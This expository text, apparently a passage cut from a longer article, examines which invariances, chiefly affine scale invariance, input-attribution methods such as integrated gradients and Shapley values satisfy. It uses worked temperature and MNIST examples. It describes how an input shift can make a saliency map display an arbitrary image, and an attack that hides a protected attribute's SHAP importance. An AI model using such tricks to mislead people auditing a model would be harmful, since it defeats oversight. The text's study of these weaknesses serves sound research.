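# Which invariances an input-attribution score should satisfy

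## What an attribution score is and what it means for one to be invariant

An attribution score measures how much one input of a machine-learning model contributed to the model's output, or to the prediction of some target. For example, a bank's model might turn an applicant's income, debts and years of employment into a lending score. An attribution method then gives each input a number, typically positive if the input raised the lending score and negative if it lowered it. For an image classifier the inputs are pixels, and people usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture, often called a saliency map. Developers use attribution scores to debug models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also suggests them for doctors who want to know which part of a scan led a network to its recommendation.

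Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It is hard to test experimentally which method is right. One common test scrambles the pixels with the highest scores and records how far the output falls, but the output may fall only because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a bad model or a side effect of altering the data, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any good score should have. An invariance is an axiom requiring the scores to stay the same under a particular change.

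### Function, baseline and score

The model is a function f that takes n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number. For a classifier that scores many classes, f is the score of one chosen class. An attribution method returns a list φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ), where φᵢ is the attribution score of input i.

Many methods also need a baseline x′, a reference input against which to measure contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this on the grounds that people blame an outcome on a cause by comparing it with what would have happened without the cause, and the baseline represents that absence. Common choices are a black image, a vector of zeros and the mean of the data. The choice can change the scores considerably. Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as baseline, integrated gradients (a method defined below) gives ½ to each input. With (1, 0) as baseline,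 it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from its baseline value. Both results are correct, since they measure contribution relative to different baselines.

Different weights, the numbers set by training inside a neural network, can implement the same function f. Let ReLU(z), a standard building block of networks, equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then 3·ReLU(2x) and 6·ReLU(x) have different weights but equal outputs for every x. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) treats an attribution method as an operation on the function alone, but acknowledges that one could define methods on the implementation instead. Some existing methods are defined this way, and they can give different scores for two networks whose outputs are always equal.

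A score may concern one prediction, such as why an applicant got a low lending score, or a whole dataset, such as how much the model relies on income across all applicants. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, a dataset-level score that measures how much predictive accuracy the model gains, on average over the data, from having each input. *Discovering Nonlinear Relations with Minimum Predictive Information Regularization* (Wu, Breuel and colleagues, 2020) presents another dataset-level score, minimum predictive information. The method adds noise of learned strength to each of several time series, trains a model to predict well while letting through as little information as possible, and scores each series by how much information still gets through.

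In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) set aside importance across the training data, which they treat as a different problem from explaining a prediction. The two can differ. For example, an input that the model never uses can still have a positive SAGE score, because it may carry information about the inputs that the model does use.

### Six methods and their formulas

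The simplest score is the gradient:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

It is the rate at which the output changes when input i changes by a tiny amount. On image classifiers, maps of the gradient look noisy, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply over distances too small to mean anything. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over m copies of the input with a little random noise εₖ added to each:

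φᵢ = (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + εₖ, where εₖ is normal noise with standard deviation σ

A rate is not yet a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the gap with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10. But if the investor put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of the final capital and the second for 100. (Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" score and the contribution a "global" one. Most other authors use those words for the difference between one prediction and a whole dataset.) Gradient times input gives the contribution in a linear model like this one, by multiplying each input's rate by its value:

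φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

It goes wrong where the function flattens out. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the only input no credit for the whole rise. They designed integrated gradients to avoid this:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

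This is the gradient averaged along the straight line from baseline to input, multiplied by the change in input i. For the flattening function, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½ and the change is 2, so the score is 1.

Occlusion needs no gradient. It is the drop in output when one input goes to a fixed value and the others stay put:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

The baseline Shapley value comes from the theory of how to share a cost among the people who caused it. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values, and let s be the number of inputs in S. Then

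φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i added) − v(S)], summed over every S that leaves out i

This score for input i is the average change in the output when input i is switched from its baseline to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the inputs one at a time. The number of orders grows very quickly with n, so for large models people sample some of them. Even one order takes n evaluations of the model, which is 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. By comparison, Sundararajan and colleagues compute integrated gradients with 20 to 300 evaluations.

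Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT instead start at the output and pass credit backwards through the network's layers to the inputs.

### Completeness, dummy and linearity

Three axioms recur throughout the literature, and we can check all three on one small function, f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3x₁ + x₁x₂, which does not depend on x₃. The output is 5 at the input x = (1, 2, 5) and 0 at the all-zeros baseline.

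| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| SmoothGrad (average over many copies) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The Shapley row averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can switch on. If x₁ switches on first, it adds 3 and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ switches on first, it adds 0 and x₁ then adds 5. The averages are 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

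*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is 5 here. The baseline Shapley value always satisfies it, and integrated gradients does so wherever the function is smooth enough for the integral to be defined. Occlusion's scores add up to more than 5 here because removing either x₁ or x₂ also removes the product x₁x₂, so both inputs get full credit for it. Completeness matters most where people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium. It also lets readers interpret a score of 4 as 4 units of the change in output, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

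The *dummy axiom* requires a score of zero for any input on which the function does not depend. All six methods give x₃ zero, but some widely used scores violate the axiom. One is a version of the Shapley value that fills in missing inputs by averaging the output over the data rows that match the known inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to the function y² on data where x and y are both 5 in one rare row and much smaller elsewhere. In that row, knowing x is as good as knowing y, so the two inputs get about 11.25 each, although x does not appear in the function. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, the other seven also received non-zero scores. Someone auditing a model for discrimination could conclude from such a score that the model uses an attribute it ignores.

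A method satisfies *linearity* if its scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of its scores for each function. The example is the sum of 3x₁ and x₁x₂. Integrated gradients gives (3, 0, 0) for 3x₁ and (1, 1, 0) for x₁x₂, which add up to the (4, 1, 0) in the table. All six methods are linear, which is useful when a model is a weighted vote of several smaller ones.

Two methods can satisfy all of these axioms and still give different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number everywhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The baseline Shapley value attributes ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that a preference between the two results is somewhat subjective.

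### The form of an invariance claim

To state an invariance one has to specify a set of changes, what to carry along with each change, and what must then stay the same. If a change g turns the model f, the input x and the baseline x′ into gf, gx and gx′, the claim is that

φ(gf, gx, gx′) = φ(f, x, x′) for every g in the set.

When an input is transformed, it is easy to overlook that the model and the data must change to match. Covert and colleagues give the example of a model that takes gene counts as inputs. If an analyst replaces a count with its logarithm, the model must first undo the logarithm, and the dataset must change too because SAGE is a dataset-level score. The SAGE scores then stay exactly the same, as they would for any other invertible function of an input. If the analyst had fed logarithms to the original model, its outputs would have changed, and nobody would expect the scores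 to stay the same. Checking that the outputs are equal before and after the transformation is a good first test of whether everything has been changed to match.

Different sets of changes give different invariances. Affine scale invariance means that the score stays the same when an input is given a new unit or zero point and the baseline and model are rewritten to match. Implementation invariance means that the score stays the same when the same function is computed with new weights or a new architecture, with the input and baseline unchanged. Wu and colleagues prove that minimum predictive information is invariant to both affine changes of the inputs and changes of weights that preserve the function. They remark that L1 penalties, which grow with the size of a model's weights, are invariant to neither.

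Sometimes an attribution score should move with the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider a model that detects abnormal heartbeats wherever they occur in an electrocardiogram. If the recording is shifted in time, with whatever runs off the end reappearing at the start, the prediction stays the same. A saliency map that highlighted the abnormal beat should then highlight it at its new position. This property is equivariance, φ(gx) = gφ(x), whereas invariance would be φ(gx) = φ(x). A list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction has no position in time, so it should be invariant.

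Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that gradient-based and perturbation-based attributions are equivariant when the change only rearranges the inputs and leaves the baseline the same. An all-black image meets the baseline condition, but a randomly drawn baseline generally does not. In their experiments, Gradient SHAP, which uses a random baseline, produced maps that failed to follow the input even though the model's predictions were exactly the same. When they tested models whose predictions changed slightly, the gradients often followed the input much less faithfully than the near-constant predictions would suggest, so a small change in the outputs can accompany a large change in the scores.

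### The argument for invariance and its limit

Suppose two analysts apply the same attribution method to the same model and the same case, and their descriptions of the model and case differ only by convention. If their scores differ, the difference must come from the convention. Each analyst's scores therefore depend on the convention as well as the model, and neither analyst can tell from the scores alone how much the convention contributes.

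Smilkov and colleagues give an example. If an image format codes black as 0, gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0, so it never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. If the format codes white as 0 instead, and we adjust the classifier so that it makes the same decisions, the ball can get nonzero scores while the white background scores 0.

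The argument depends heavily on the words "only by convention". Which changes are irrelevant depends on what the score is for, so a formula can't settle the question, and each proposed invariance needs its own defence. For example, someone who wants to know which inputs drive the output has little reason to care which of two equivalent sets of weights training reached, but the difference may matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how the network arrives at its output.

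Satisfying an invariance does not show that a score is good, even when the invariance is justified. A method that gives every input a score of zero, whatever the model, is invariant under any change and also satisfies the dummy axiom and linearity. It counts as an attribution method under Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's definition, which, as they point out, includes many methods that do not track importance at all.

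Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, found the same difficulty with a related property, the stability of scores under small changes of the input. The most stable explanation is a constant one, which they call vacuous. They therefore pair stability with infidelity, the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes as the input is perturbed. The all-zero method always predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise warns that naively minimising sensitivity leads to a constant and trivial explanation. However, Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing made explanations both more stable and more faithful in most of their tests.

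It is also easy to make an explanation invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar show that averaging an explanation over all the changes in a finite set of symmetries does this, and they recommend it for explanations that ought to be invariant. But the heartbeat map ought to move with the signal. Averaging a correct map over every possible shift would make it useless, because every moment of the recording would get the same score.

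Completeness rules out the all-zero method, because zeros cannot sum to f(x) − f(x′) when the output differs from its baseline value. It still allows a method that divides f(x) − f(x′) equally among the inputs. This method is complete and linear, and it is invariant under any change that preserves the number of inputs and the two outputs, including new units and new weights. In the example above, it would give 5/3 to each input, including x₃, and of the axioms defined here, only the dummy axiom forbids giving x₃ a nonzero score.

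## Changing the unit or zero point of an input

Suppose a model takes temperature in Celsius as an input, and someone rewrites it to accept Fahrenheit. The new model converts each reading to Celsius and then does what the old model did, so it makes the same prediction for the same day. Affine scale invariance requires the attribution scores to stay the same as well.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the exact statement. Let T convert input i and leave the other inputs alone:

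T(x) = (x₁, …, cxᵢ + d, …, xₙ), where c is not zero

A method A is affine scale invariant if, for every such T,

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

Here F is the model, x the input, x′ the baseline and F∘T⁻¹ the rewritten model, which undoes the conversion and then applies F. The constant c changes the unit and d moves the zero point. A negative c reverses the scale, as when a bank replaces a customer's balance with the amount the customer owes. To convert several inputs, one applies the rule to each in turn. The equation applies to every input's score, so converting the temperature must not change the score for humidity either. The equation also converts the baseline, and researchers disagree about whether a fair test has to do that.

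### How each method responds

Write G for the rewritten model F∘T⁻¹. One new unit is worth 1/c old units, so by the chain rule

∂G/∂xᵢ at T(x) = (1/c) · ∂F/∂xᵢ at x

and the gradients for the other inputs stay the same. The gradient therefore survives a shift, where c = 1, but a rescaling divides it by c. As a rate this is correct, since a change of one degree Fahrenheit really does have a smaller effect than a change of one degree Celsius. The trouble starts when someone uses gradients to rank inputs that have different units. Pixels all share one unit, so recoding an image from the range 0–1 to the range 0–255 divides every gradient by 255 and leaves the pattern of the heatmap as it was.

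Gradient times input behaves the other way round. After the conversion, the score of input i is

(cxᵢ + d) · (1/c) · ∂F/∂xᵢ = (xᵢ + d/c) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Multiplying an input by c divides its gradient by c, so gradient times input stays the same. Adding d to the rescaled input changes the score by d/c times the original gradient. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) instead multiplies the gradient by the input's difference from a baseline, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ. This score stays the same under both changes, as long as the baseline is rescaled and shifted with the input.

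Integrated gradients, which multiplies the distance from the baseline by the average gradient along the path, works for the same reason. Converting both endpoints multiplies the distance by c. It also maps the straight line between the old endpoints onto the straight line between the new ones, because

T(x′ + α(x − x′)) = T(x′) + α(T(x) − T(x′))

Each gradient along the new line is therefore 1/c times the gradient at the matching point of the old line. The product is unchanged for any c and d. Neither factor changes for unconverted inputs.

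Whether the scores stay the same after a change of unit depends on the path as well as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list a variant of integrated gradients, Guided IG, whose path depends on the size of the gradients. Rescaling one input changes the size of its gradient relative to the others, so it can change the path and therefore the scores, even if the analyst converts the baseline correctly.

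The baseline Shapley value uses only the model's outputs on mixtures of the input and the baseline, not its gradients. Mixing T(x) and T(x′) gives T of the corresponding mixture of x and x′, and G's output there equals F's output on the original mixture. Every v(S) is therefore unchanged, and so are the scores. The same argument applies to occlusion. It doesn't require T to be affine, so both methods are also invariant to nonlinear rescalings.

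Sundararajan and Najmi note that the version of the Shapley value that averages over matching rows of data is affine scale invariant, although it violates the dummy axiom. Whether two rows match does not depend on the unit. When exact matches were rare, Sundararajan and Najmi treated two values as matching if they differed by less than a set fraction (0.1 or 0.2) of the input's standard deviation, a margin that rescales with the data when the unit changes.

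SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is unaffected by shifts. But if the standard deviation σ of the noise is fixed, changing the unit can do more than rescale the score. Noise of size σ in the new unit is noise of size σ/|c| in the old one, so the method smooths over a different distance. For example, the function ReLU(C), where C is a temperature in Celsius, has gradient 1 above freezing and 0 below. At C = 1 with σ = 1, about 84% of the noisy copies lie above freezing, so the score is 0.84. In Fahrenheit, with σ still equal to 1, about 96% of the copies lie above freezing and the gradient there is 1/1.8, so the score is 0.54. Multiplying by 1.8 to undo the change of unit gives 0.96 rather than 0.84. On images the effect can be much larger. Noise with σ = 0.2 is considerable for pixels between 0 and 1, but it has almost no effect for pixels between 0 and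 255, so SmoothGrad is close to the plain gradient there.

Setting the noise level relative to the range of the inputs avoids this. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, report that Smilkov and colleagues recommended setting σ as a fraction of that range, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a setting of 0.2 times the range with 50 noisy copies. A change of unit multiplies the inputs and their range by the same factor, so the noise scales with them. If the columns of a data table use different units, each column needs its own range. This corrects only the smoothing, so if SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, rescaling the input by c still divides the result by c.

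### A worked example with temperature

Suppose an ice-cream kiosk predicts its daily sales from the temperature C in degrees Celsius and the hours of sunshine h, using f = 3C + 2h. On a day with C = 20 and h = 10, the model predicts 80 sales. The baseline is zero for both inputs. For a linear model, integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value both give each input a score equal to its weight times its difference from the baseline. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, point out that the two methods agree on every differentiable model that is a sum of functions of single inputs.

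In Fahrenheit, the same day has temperature t = 68, and the rewritten model f = 3(t − 32)/1.8 + 2h again gives 80. Kelvin is useful for comparison because it has the same unit as Celsius but a different zero point. The table gives the score for temperature.

| Method | Celsius | Kelvin | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Gradient times input | 60 | 879.5 | 113.3 |
| Integrated gradients or baseline Shapley value, baseline converted | 60 | 60 | 60 |
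| Integrated gradients or baseline Shapley value, baseline left at 0 | 60 | 879.5 | 113.3 |

Sunshine has a gradient of 2 and scores 20 by the other methods, whichever temperature scale is used. By gradient, temperature therefore ranks above sunshine in Celsius (3 against 2) and below it in Fahrenheit (1.67 against 2). If the kiosk recorded sunshine in minutes, sunshine's gradient would fall to 2/60, or about 0.03, far below that of temperature on either scale.

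The integrated gradients score for temperature stays at 60 if the baseline is converted to 32°F. If the baseline is left at the number 0, it moves from the freezing point of water to 0°F, which is −17.8°C, and the score rises to 113.3. That score is correct for a different comparison, between a day at 68°F and a day at 0°F. Checking completeness does not reveal the switch, because the model predicts −53.3 sales at the new baseline and the two scores, 113.3 and 20, add up to exactly 80 − (−53.3). In Kelvin, the unconverted baseline is absolute zero, so temperature gets a score of 879.5 on a day with 80 predicted sales.

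### The Kindermans experiments

The best-known experiments, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017), predate most of this algebra. The paper proposed that a saliency method should match the model's sensitivity to input transformations, a requirement it called input invariance. If a transformation doesn't change the predictions, it shouldn't change the explanation.

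To test this, they needed two networks that made identical predictions on shifted and unshifted data. They got the second network from the first by changing only the biases of its first layer, which are the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum of inputs. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b₁ computes wᵀx + b₁. If every input image x becomes x + m, where m is a fixed image, the new bias is

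b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

and the unit computes wᵀ(x + m) + b₁ − wᵀm = wᵀx + b₁, as before. Everything after the first layer is then identical too. In the notation above, the second network is F∘T⁻¹ with c = 1 for every pixel.

The first network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and Kindermans and colleagues trained it for 10 epochs on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second network took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ranged from −1 to 0. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. Kindermans and colleagues then compared the two networks' heatmaps by eye.

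The plain gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternNet each gave identical heatmaps. The last two are meant to find the input patterns that excite a network's units. The methods that divide the output among the inputs had mixed results. One of these, deep Taylor decomposition, passes credit backwards through the layers and needs a reference point, or root, for each unit. With a root of zero, it is equivalent to layer-wise relevance propagation.

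Kindermans and colleagues also tried two shifts that differed from pixel to pixel. One added an image of a chequered box to every input. For the other they drew a cat and worked backwards to find a shift that would make the cat appear in the explanation. If ŝ is the desired heatmap and g the gradient at a chosen digit x, the shift is

m = ŝ/g − x

with the division carried out pixel by pixel. Gradient times input then gives g · (x + m) = ŝ, which is the cat. They clipped the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible.

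| Method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | Chequered box | Drawn cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero root | changed | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution root | same | same | same |

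In the cat experiment, every method in the table except the last produced a visible cat as its explanation of why the network recognised a digit, although the shift was designed only to distort the scores from gradient times input. Whether SmoothGrad passed the uniform-shift test depended on which method's scores it averaged.

The PatternAttribution root passed because it depends on how the inputs vary with the unit's output y. For a linear unit, the root is x − a·wᵀx with

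a = cov[x, y] / (wᵀcov[x, y])

Adding a constant to x does not change a covariance. In the linear case, rescaling would not change the scores either, because multiplying input i by c multiplies aᵢ by c and divides wᵢ by c, and the scores depend only on the product of the two. However, the method needs a dataset as well as a model.

The plain gradient passed partly because Kindermans and colleagues tested only shifts. If an input is multiplied by c, dividing its first-layer weights by c keeps the network's output the same but also divides the gradient by c, so the gradient would have failed a rescaling test. In the kiosk example, they tested the change from Celsius to Kelvin but not the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They acknowledged this limit and said they had aimed only to show that at least one harmless transformation breaks many methods.

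Kindermans and colleagues saw the cat as a warning about manipulation, because anyone who controls the preprocessing could choose what the explanation shows without changing any prediction. A cat in the heatmap of a digit is easy to spot, but they doubted that anyone would notice the same trick in a model for audio or text.

Later attempts to quantify the test have not always kept the two networks matched. Zhou and colleagues measured the rank correlation between explanations before and after a shift. The plain gradient scored only 0.50 in their main results, and 0.03 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In the Kindermans construction the two gradients are equal, so the correlation should be 1. The networks were therefore probably not exact counterparts, which could happen if the second was trained afresh on the shifted data. Zhou and colleagues suspected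 that the CIFAR-10 score was low because the network was only 59% accurate, but accuracy doesn't affect the correlation if the second network is an exact rewriting of the first. SmoothGrad scored higher than the plain gradient, at 0.59, but this may only mean that smoothing makes the heatmaps of two different networks more alike.

### Whether to convert the baseline

Integrated gradients fails the Kindermans test with a zero baseline, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, Sundararajan and Najmi, and Feng and colleagues all describe it as invariant to the same kind of shift. Both results are correct because the definition of affine scale invariance replaces the baseline x′ with T(x′), whereas Kindermans and colleagues kept the baseline at zero.

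MNIST digits are white on black, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. After the shift, black is −1 and white is 0, so the zero baseline changes from a black image to a white one. The two heatmaps differ because the first compares the network's response to the digit with its response to a black image, and the second compares it with the response to a white image. The second heatmap is complete and correctly divides the difference between the network's outputs for the digit and for a white image, so Kindermans and colleagues go too far in calling it an incorrect attribution. The mistake would be to read it as a comparison with a black image.

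The black baseline passed the uniform shift test because Kindermans and colleagues set it to the lowest pixel value in the dataset and computed that value after the shift, so the baseline moved from 0 to −1 with the pixels. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objected that letting one baseline move while holding the other still "lacks fairness". When Tan shifted every pixel and the zero baseline by 0.5, integrated gradients gave the same explanation as before.

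Tan also reported that a cross-shaped shift, which changed only some pixels, altered the explanation even when the baseline was shifted to match, and concluded that every baseline fails on such shifts. This conflicts with the algebra. If G(z + m) = F(z) for every input z, the gradients of G along the path from x′ + m to x + m equal those of F along the path from x′ to x, whether or not m is uniform. So either the second network did not exactly undo the shift or the baseline did not receive the same shift as the input. One possible cause is a convolutional first layer, which uses the same bias at every position and so cannot cancel a shift that varies across the image. The fully connected layer in the Kindermans experiments has a separate weight for every pixel, so its biases can cancel any shift.

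Tan's explanation was that the cross-shaped shift distorts a curve of the model's uncertainty. But that curve covers only images whose pixels all have the same value. After the shift, the relevant path no longer runs through such images, so the curve gives little information about that path.

By the same algebra, integrated gradients with a converted baseline passes the tests with the chequered box and the cat. The converted baseline is a black image plus either the box or the clipped shift, so subtracting it from the input cancels the added pattern.

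There is still a case for treating the baseline as fixed. Kindermans and colleagues regarded it as a setting that the user has to choose because the method does not determine it, and many users choose zero. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, defines integrated gradients for an arbitrary baseline and then uses zero in practice. If a team's procedure is "integrated gradients with a baseline of zero", a colleague who recodes the images and follows the same procedure will get different heatmaps. Users rely on this procedure, which is not invariant even though the formula is. Converting the baseline also requires knowing how the inputs were changed, so an analyst who receives data with a hidden pattern already added cannot add that pattern to the baseline.

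Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes a version of the test that counts a change in the scores as a failure. By default, it shifts the inputs by −1, adjusts the model's bias and checks whether the scores have changed. Its documented settings cover the size of the shift but not a matching change of baseline, so a baseline supplied as a fixed number would not shift with the inputs. Someone who runs the test on integrated gradients with a zero baseline should expect a failure and attribute it to the choice of zero.

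Let b be a rule that computes a baseline from the data. Integrated gradients combined with b is invariant if applying b to the converted data gives T of the original baseline. The table shows whether common baseline rules for images meet this condition, including under the change that swaps black and white by replacing each pixel value x with 1 − x.

| Rule for the baseline | Same shift for every pixel | Different shift for each pixel | Black and white swapped |
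|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | fails | fails | fails |
| Lowest value in the whole dataset | follows | fails | fails |
| Blurred copy of the input | follows | fails | follows |
| Mean of each pixel over the dataset | follows | follows | follows |
| Images drawn from the dataset | follows | follows | follows |

The zero rule follows a pure rescaling, because c times 0 is 0. The lowest-value rule fails the swap because the lowest value now represents white, so the rule picks a white image instead of a black one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients as averaging integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, typically the data. This method follows all three changes if the analyst converts the data too.

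Tan proposes another rule, which is to use the input where the model's predicted probabilities are spread most evenly over the classes. Converting the inputs doesn't change the predictions, so the most uncertain input in the new unit is the same input as before, converted. If the search covers all possible inputs and there is a single maximum, the chosen input converts correctly under every affine change. In practice Tan finds the maximum by gradient ascent, whose steps depend on the unit, so the search may end at a different point after a rescaling. In a version restricted to images whose pixels all have the same value, the chosen input converts correctly only under changes that treat all pixels alike. *FRInGe* also defines its reference by the model's predictions, so the reference itself has no input unit.

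The dispute over whether to convert the baseline or keep it does not arise for the input rearrangements that Crabbé and van der Schaar study, because their guarantees require a baseline that the rearrangement does not change.

Converting the baseline seems the better convention for judging a formula. A baseline is meant to represent something, such as an absent object or a freezing day, and it should still represent the same thing after the unit or zero point changes. In a lending example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the baseline matches a rejected applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant could do differently. If the bank switches from dollars to euros, the baseline income should be converted too. Feng and colleagues similarly hold that the application should determine the baseline, and that zeros and means are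 not always good choices. But the Kindermans experiments remain good evidence against using a zero baseline without saying what it represents.

Zero may be special for some quantities, such as the dose of a drug or the brightness of a pixel, and a score can respect this while satisfying affine scale invariance. If no drug is the natural reference, the baseline is still no drug when a new scale gives that state a different number.

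Recent tests show that the choice of baseline can greatly affect benchmark scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 ImageNet images using the DiffID benchmark, where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with an image of the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. The paper's spectral variant, which follows a different path, varied much less, scoring between 0.314 and 0.345. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines with another variant and found effects that depended on the network and followed no general pattern. On one network, EVA-02, baselines of zeros and ones scored almost the same (0.537 on a test where lower is better), while a baseline made by rearranging windows of the image scored 0.659.

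These tests deliberately changed the baseline and kept the image encoding fixed. Recoding the images but leaving the baseline at zero has the same effect unintentionally. Good average performance does not show that this change is harmless, because two baselines can perform equally well over hundreds of images and still give different heatmaps for a particular image.

### Normalising the data as a remedy

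Kindermans and colleagues suggested a partial remedy, which is to normalise the data before computing any scores. The usual form of normalisation, standardisation, replaces each input by its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/sᵢ

where μᵢ is the mean of input i over a dataset and sᵢ its standard deviation. If someone converts the raw data with a positive c, the mean becomes cμᵢ + d and the standard deviation becomes csᵢ, so zᵢ comes out the same. The model as a function of z is then the same as well, and any attribution method applied to it gives the same scores as before. This rescues even the plain gradient. A negative c reverses the sign of zᵢ, and therefore of the gradient, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline still give the same result.

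Suppose temperature in the kiosk's records has a mean of 15°C and a standard deviation of 5°C, and sunshine has a mean of 6 hours and a standard deviation of 4 hours. The day is one standard deviation above the mean on both. The gradient per standard deviation is 3 × 5 = 15 for temperature and 2 × 4 = 8 for sunshine. In Fahrenheit, the mean temperature is 59 and the standard deviation is 9, so the gradient per standard deviation is 1.67 × 9, which is still 15.

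But the scores now depend on the kiosk's records. If the temperatures had come from an island with a mean of 19°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, the gradient for temperature would be 3 and sunshine would rank first, even though the model and the day are the same. This dependence may be useful for finding which input explains why this day differs from the kiosk's usual days. For someone who wants to know how the model treats this one day, it replaces one outside influence on the scores with another.

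Normalisation also sets a baseline, usually implicitly. Zero in standardised units is the mean of the data. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026) explicitly takes "the zero input in standardized coordinates" as its baseline. In the kiosk example, integrated gradients with this baseline gives temperature a score of 15, compared with 60 when the baseline was a freezing day. If the kiosk instead rescaled its data so that the coldest day on record was 0 and the hottest was 1, the score with a zero baseline would change again. The phrase "a zero baseline" is therefore ambiguous without specifying whether zero is taken before or after normalisation.

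Normalisation works only when it counters the exact transformation applied to the input. Subtracting a single average brightness from every pixel undoes a uniform shift but leaves the chequered box in place, whereas subtracting a separate mean for each pixel removes both. Kindermans and colleagues accepted this limitation and called for a more systematic way of choosing reference points. Reporting the baseline in the original units would help readers judge whether 0°C or the average day is a sensible comparison.

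Normalisation also does not correct for preprocessing that is not affine. Binning, for example, is a common step that replaces an exact age of 37 with a range such as 30 to 39. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that such preprocessing choices can substantially change the scores from SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value. It also describes an attack that uses such choices to hide the importance of a protected attribute with little effect on the predictions.

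*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) followed this up by measuring how much the scores vary when nothing has changed, to separate a method's randomness from the effect of binning. Binning flipped the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but a large majority had a materially different SHAP score. Because binning discards information, no rewritten model can undo it exactly, so these results are not evidence against affine scale invariance.

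## What affine invariance implies when joined to other axioms

Affine scale invariance excludes few methods by itself. Integrated gradients, the baseline Shapley value and occlusion all satisfy it, and they often disagree. Combined with other axioms, it can narrow the choice to a single method. Economists proved the first results of this kind while studying how people should share a bill.

### Sharing a cost

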